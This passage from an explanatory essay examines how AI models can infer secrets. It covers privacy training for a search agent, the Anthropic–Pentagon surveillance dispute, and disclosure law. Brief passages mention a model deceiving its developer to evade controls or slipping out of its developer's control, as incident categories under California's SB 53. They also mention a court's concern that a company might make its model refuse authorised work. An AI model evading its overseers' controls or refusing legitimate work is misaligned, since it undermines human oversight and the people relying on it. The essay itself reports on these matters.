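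The researchers had another model play an eavesdropper, such as a search provider, who sees every web search in order but none of the private files. They counted it as a leak when the eavesdropper could at least partly answer a private question about the company, or state a private fact without being asked. The main results are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Version of the agent | Solved the whole chain | Leaked |
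|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve the task | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for the task and for privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with an instruction to protect privacy | 57.4% | 5.1% |
| Trained for both, with all names removed from searches | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training only for the task made leaks worse, partly because the agent learned to search more (7.4 times per chain, compared with 3.8). Telling the original model to be careful reduced its leaks only to 25.5%.

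The remedy was to penalise revealing searches during training. A classifier estimated the probability that a batch of searches would leak something, first on its own and then together with the recent ones. If the earlier searches had a 30% chance of leaking and the new batch had a 20% chance, each would fall below the 50% threshold. But if the chance for both together was 80%, the agent received a penalty of 0.3, the amount above the threshold. The trained agent still searched more often than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of its searches, down from 42.9%.

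The 6.5% is probably too low for a more capable eavesdropper. The model that judged the leaks had also written the private questions and labelled the classifier's training data. With Claude Opus 4.7 as eavesdropper and judge on 100 of the chains, the leak rate was 52.0% for the original model, 75.7% after task training and 14.3% after privacy training. The order is the same, so privacy training does seem to work. The test favours the eavesdropper, though, because few real ones would see every search for one task separated from everyone else's.

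This method checks the record over time before each search is sent. A fund or law firm has good reason to install it, since a search provider could otherwise work out which takeover the firm was researching. The man looking for the witness has no such reason, and a company that wanted to stop him would have to keep the kind of record that Gurung and colleagues were trying to make harmless.

### Access, and the Pentagon's purchased data

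A company can also refuse a customer altogether. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Limiting what an approved customer does is harder, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon in early 2026.

Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance clashed with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" mainly over the records about Americans that agencies buy from data brokers. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* describes a 2022 intelligence report which found that agencies considered such data "publicly available" and thought they could analyse it without a warrant. The report also warned that the data could reveal intimate details of people's lives.

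Bang and Gallagher, citing the New York Times, report that Anthropic agreed to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under the main US eavesdropping law, but refused to allow analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans. The Atlantic's account, which The Decoder summarises, lists chatbot questions, search histories, GPS movements and card transactions among the data the Pentagon could have cross-referenced. Near the end of the talks, the Pentagon was ready to drop vague phrases such as "as appropriate" from its promises, but the two sides still disagreed about bulk data.

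Amodei argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with what AI could do with these records. The civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic with a brief on how much data the government collects and the dangers of applying AI to it.

The Pentagon thought the restriction was unnecessary. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". The Pentagon also objected to a supplier setting the terms. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argued that a company embedded in military systems cannot reserve "a private veto over lawful operations".

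Parnell's assurance settles little, because the Pentagon doesn't count its purchases as mass surveillance. The objection to a private veto is stronger, because voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, and a supplier that could switch off an army's software in wartime would have real power over that army. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

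On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be labelled a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day Hegseth gave the order.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract, which allows "all lawful purposes", but a clause added on March 2 prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. OpenAI also keeps the models on its cloud, where it can run its own filters, and keeps security-cleared staff involved.

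The Pentagon had thus accepted, within days, a limit on the kind of data it had fought Anthropic over. But Tech Policy Press points out that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could weaken that limit. An agency that searched the movements of a million phones for a few foreign agents could say it had tracked the phones' American owners only incidentally.

The courts have disagreed about the blacklisting. A federal judge in California ruled in the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, considering a different legal power, sided with the Pentagon 2–1 (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do work the department considered authorised.

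On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The case is about whether the Pentagon may blacklist a supplier, so it is unlikely to settle whether an agency needs a warrant to run a model on records it has bought.

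### Reporters, researchers and security analysts

A rule against suspicious patterns of questions mostly burdens people whose honest work resembles abuse. A reporter trying to find a minister's undeclared house would ask about views, bus routes and lettings, as would the person pursuing the witness. Security analysts collect the names, jobs and email addresses of a firm's staff to see how easily a criminal could impersonate them. Researchers measuring how well agents can profile people have to let the agents build profiles.

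AI companies could give such users wider access after verifying their identities. This would work best for security analysts, who can show written permission from the firm they are testing, and for researchers whose subjects have consented. A reporter investigating a minister can't ask the minister for permission. Press credentials would help staff at large newspapers but not someone like Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote about the hydrogen bomb, and AI companies would have to decide who counts as a journalist. The reporter would also leave a record of the investigation, under a real name, with a company that a court could order to hand it over.

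The burden is easiest to justify where a mistake could get someone killed and the forbidden subject is narrow, as with a hidden person's address or a nuclear weapon. A reporter wrongly refused help with an address can still knock on doors, but a witness whose address gets out may have to move again. Even in these cases, a company could keep the records only briefly and have a person review them before it closes an account. The burden is harder to justify for ship movements and company revenue, because many people have good reasons to ask about them.

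## Who must be told when a model works out a secret

An AI company that keeps records of what its users ask will sometimes find that its model has already revealed a secret to someone. In most cases, no law requires the company or the user to tell anyone. In the submarine case, the student doesn't have to warn the navy, report to the government or announce the finding to the public. Nuclear law, patent law, company law and the new AI laws contain exceptions, but legislators wrote nearly all of them to address something other than inference.

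### Nuclear discoveries and secret patents

The Atomic Energy Act is the closest Congress has come to requiring people to report a secret they infer. Under the U.S. Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports*, anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must send the government a complete description. They must do so within 180 days of first discovering, or first having reason to believe, that it has such a use. An inventor who applies for a patent within that time does not have to file a report, because the Patent Office must give the nuclear authorities access to the application.

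The duty covers a better fuel rod for a power station as well as a bomb, and there is no exception for work done from public sources. A physicist who used a model to derive a new weapon design from textbooks would have to report it. The physicist could argue that a design the government already had is not a "discovery", but has no way to check whether the government had it, so reporting would be safer. Since the design might be Restricted Data, it would also be wise to ask the Department of Energy how to send it before emailing it.

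The Act is awkward to apply to AI because the duty falls on the person who makes the discovery. If the model did nearly all the work, the duty might fall on the user, the company or nobody. The 180 days may not have begun if the design is in a chat log that no one has read.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this power extends to inventions that the government neither owns nor controls. An order lasts a year, but the Office can renew it whenever an agency says that the national interest still requires it, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). An inventor who wilfully breaks an order can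 go to prison for up to two years.

New secrecy orders rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in fiscal 2024, when 6,471 were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Figures the Office's director gave Congress imply about 466,000 new applications in 2024, or about one new order for every 1,300 applications (Squires, 2026). Agencies lifted only 40 orders that year. None of the new orders applied to private inventors (those who were not government employees or contractors), compared with 25 the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, reports 18 orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025 and 6,543 orders in force altogether.

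Most of what models infer will never reach the Patent Office. Nobody can patent a sailing date or a revenue figure, and someone who posts an invention online without applying for a patent gives the Office no chance to object.

### Warning the holder first

People who find security flaws in software have a routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder writes privately to the software's maker, sets a deadline for fixing the flaw, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so people can install the fix. The private warning protects users, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report indefinitely.

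In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used a version of this routine for a problem much bigger than a software bug. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so in principle anyone could have worked them out. An intelligence agency may already have done so without disclosing it.

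The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the private conversations began in the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause the work. On December 2 the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect these newer methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials saw no immediate threat, but researchers expected attacks to improve.

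The routine for disclosing software flaws did not fit perfectly, because nobody can patch a mathematical fact. Every bank, hospital and ministry that uses the affected methods has to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing them in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and a 90-day deadline would have run out well before then. Neither company has mentioned a deadline, so outsiders cannot tell whether a delay is reasonable or indefinite.

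The NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so if it is told about a weakness, it might want to exploit it as well as fix it. International Business Times' *AI Found Weaknesses In Encryption Protecting Data* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the agency is considering priority access to significant findings, security clearances for researchers doing sensitive work, and limits on what commercial users can discover. It is unclear whether any of these would be compulsory. Priority access would give the US government the first warning of weaknesses in mathematics that every other country also relies on.

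Officials have a reason for caution, since VandeHei reports a fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. The companies' joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the opposite concern, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both concerns could be right, because a pause leaves less to steal but means defenders know less about which systems to replace first.

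Coordinated disclosure would work for the submarine until the day it sails, because the navy can change an exposed date if it is warned privately in time. The finder could then publish the date on the 15th, when it no longer matters. But publishing the method would still be dangerous, because the same tug companies will probably move the submarine next time.

A person who warns the navy also takes a risk. Since 2016 the Pentagon has run a programme for reporting flaws in its public websites, and it has promised not to pursue researchers who follow the rules. The programme covers computer systems, so a student who reports a sailing date has no similar promise. *The Progressive* sent its hydrogen-bomb article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government took the magazine to court.

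### Telling investors

In the retailer case, the retailer must tell the public. Under Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a listed company must publish, as soon as possible, inside information that directly concerns it. If the retailer's revenue is far above what investors expect, it may have to announce this before its usual results day. It may delay only if immediate publication would probably harm its legitimate interests, the withheld information does not contradict what it has already told the market, and it can keep the information confidential. Since June 2026, a company in a drawn-out process such as a merger negotiation has had to publish only the final event, not the steps towards it.

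Poelzig and Dittrich see no legal objection to a company using AI to search its own records for inside information. But they think a person must decide whether to publish it or delay, because the required notices have to name whoever is responsible.

Whether a company must use AI depends partly on a question that German lawyers dispute. Some hold that the duty to publish begins only when the company knows the information, so it has no duty to look. Poelzig and Dittrich disagree, pointing out that the ban on insider trading refers to a person who possesses inside information, while Article 17, which sets out the duty to publish, has no such wording. In their view, "as soon as possible" means as soon as a properly organised company could have published, so a company could be late even if none of its managers knew the information.

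Suppose a chain's refund records, repair logs and supplier emails together show that its best-selling heater is dangerous, but no employee has compared them. Poelzig and Dittrich would require the company to use AI only if the extra cost to the company were lower than the extra benefit to the market. The benefit is most likely to exceed the cost when the information would move the share price a lot and is spread across more internal data than people can read. The benefit is hard to measure, though, because when investors trade at an outdated price, one investor gains much of what another loses. Poelzig and Dittrich also note that a company usually has no cost advantage in finding information outside the company, so the chain would not normally have to copy the investor's method and study its own website from outside.

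An investor who may lawfully trade on an inferred revenue figure doesn't have to disclose it, since Article 17 binds only the company. Investors who publish recommendations in the EU must disclose their own interest in the shares, and those who build up large stakes must report them, but neither rule requires them to reveal the estimate. Requiring that would remove most of the reason to produce estimates, since other people could trade on them for free. An AI company whose model gave the investor the figure doesn't have to give it to other users either.

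An accurate estimate can still force the retailer to publish. Article 17 requires a company that has delayed an announcement to publish as soon as possible if a rumour is accurate enough to indicate that the information is no longer confidential. Suppose someone posts the exact revenue, 1,125 million. The retailer cannot easily tell a leak from a good inference, so it would probably have to announce the figure even if no employee had talked.

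### What AI developers must report

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of incident count:

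- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A sailing date in a chat log is none of these. Even the loss of a submarine with more than 50 people aboard might not count, because SB 53 limits catastrophic risks to a few causes: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model's evasion of control, and unsupervised conduct that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

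A bomb design would come closer. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion should not apply to a design that a model derived from public textbooks, because the design itself is not public. This is a sensible way to treat a mosaic, because it compares the model's conclusion with what is public instead of checking each piece separately. But the developer would not have to file an incident report until the design had caused harm. Before that, the model's ability to produce the design would belong in the developer's risk assessments, and the developer may redact the published versions to protect national security.

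The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for the initial report:

| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
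| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the man looking for the witness found her with a model's help and killed her, a company that had signed the code would have ten days to report after learning of the model's involvement. If the model gave him her address but she moved before he arrived, the model would have done the same thing, but there might be no reportable incident, because the code is about harm and an inference is often only a warning of it.

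The witness might have a better claim under European data-protection law. An organisation that gets someone's personal data from another source normally has to tell that person within a month. But there are exceptions for purely personal activities and for cases where telling people would take disproportionate effort. It is also unclear how the duty applies to an address that a model infers in a private chat.

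The companies' 2026 commitments to the White House are harder to assess. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration still had not published its framework for AI models in October, leaving unclear which models it covered and whether companies could still share them with foreign governments. Outsiders cannot check whether the framework requires companies to report inferred secrets. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The government learned of the encryption weaknesses through private conversations, and neither SB 53 nor the EU code clearly required the companies to report them.

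### When a reply confirms the guess

Suppose the student posts a prediction that the submarine will sail on the 14th, and an enemy gives it a 45% chance of being right. The navy then asks the website to remove the post. If the navy requests removal of 90% of correct predictions and only 10% of wrong ones, the request multiplies the odds that the date is right by nine, raising the probability from 45% to 88%.

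The navy can avoid this by treating right and wrong predictions alike. If it asked websites to remove half of all predicted sailing dates, chosen at random, a request would not reveal whether a date was correct. But half the correct dates would stay online, and the navy would spend much of its time on wrong ones. Never responding is easier. When American agencies refuse to confirm or deny something, they call it a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to recover part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The refusal protects the secret only if the agency also uses it when it has nothing to hide.

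Actions can confirm a guess too. If the navy reads the post and delays the submarine, the tug company may change its bookings, and a model monitoring the harbour could detect the change. A secrecy order reveals that some agency takes an invention seriously. If an AI model refuses to discuss the 14th after an official complains, but will still discuss other dates, that refusal can also confirm the guess.

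Silence can also mislead, as it did with the encryption weaknesses. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a week in which the NSA's request leaked while people online speculated that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA. Neither the agency nor the companies publicly confirmed or denied the request, and cryptocurrency markets were unsettled. In the joint statement, two days after the New York Times report, the companies confirmed the weaknesses but said they posed no immediate threat, which was less alarming than the rumour.

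Even that limited confirmation helps an adversary. Suppose searching for such a weakness would cost a foreign agency $50 million, and finding one would be worth $300 million. If the agency thinks the search has a 10% chance of success, the expected value is $30 million and the search is not worth the money. If it raises its estimate to 50% because of the statement, the expected value is $150 million. The agency also learns from the statement to look at the underlying mathematics rather than the post-quantum standards. But defenders need much of the same information to know what to replace. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so they at least did not reveal how to do the search or how long it takes.

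### Publishing, telling the navy or keeping quiet

The student with the sailing date has three choices.

| Choice | If the date is right | If the date is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The navy is warned, but so are its enemies | Some readers are misled, and any denial helps them rule out a date |
| Tell the navy privately | The navy can change the date before an enemy acts | The navy can ignore it |
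| Keep quiet | An enemy who made the same inference has an advantage | Nothing happens |

If the navy is friendly, it is usually best to tell it privately. The student doesn't need to be sure of the date, because the navy can check it against its own schedule in seconds. Suppose the date is right, and the navy would lose 5 units by delaying the submarine and 1,000 in an ambush. If there is a 10% chance that an enemy has made the same prediction and will act on it, the expected loss from doing nothing is 100 units, so the navy should delay. It should keep to the schedule only if that chance is below 0.5%. This calculation assumes that a delay removes the danger, which it may not if the enemy can also predict the new date.

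The navy could make such reports safer by publishing an address for them, promising not to prosecute people who use it in good faith, and announcing in advance that it will never reply. The student would then never learn whether the guess was right. Software researchers would find this silence frustrating, since they usually want credit and proof that the maker has fixed the flaw. But any reply that depended on whether the date was correct would give the secret away.

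A general legal duty to notify a secret's holder would be a mistake, because not every holder deserves a warning. Bellingcat would have had to tell the Russian army that it was tracing the missile launcher, and a reporter would have to tell a minister about an undeclared house before finding out who paid for it. Governments would not want such a duty either. The American navy, for example, would not want a student in Boston to tell Beijing that a Chinese submarine was about to be followed.

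Private notice also fails if the navy ignores it. Suppose the student sends five correct dates over a year and the tugs still follow the same routine before every departure. Publishing the next date would endanger a crew. The student could instead publish a general warning that harbour traffic gives away submarine departures, without naming the port, the clues or any date. This would give enemies a hint, as the joint statement on encryption did, but it would also let legislators and journalists ask the navy why it had not changed its routine.
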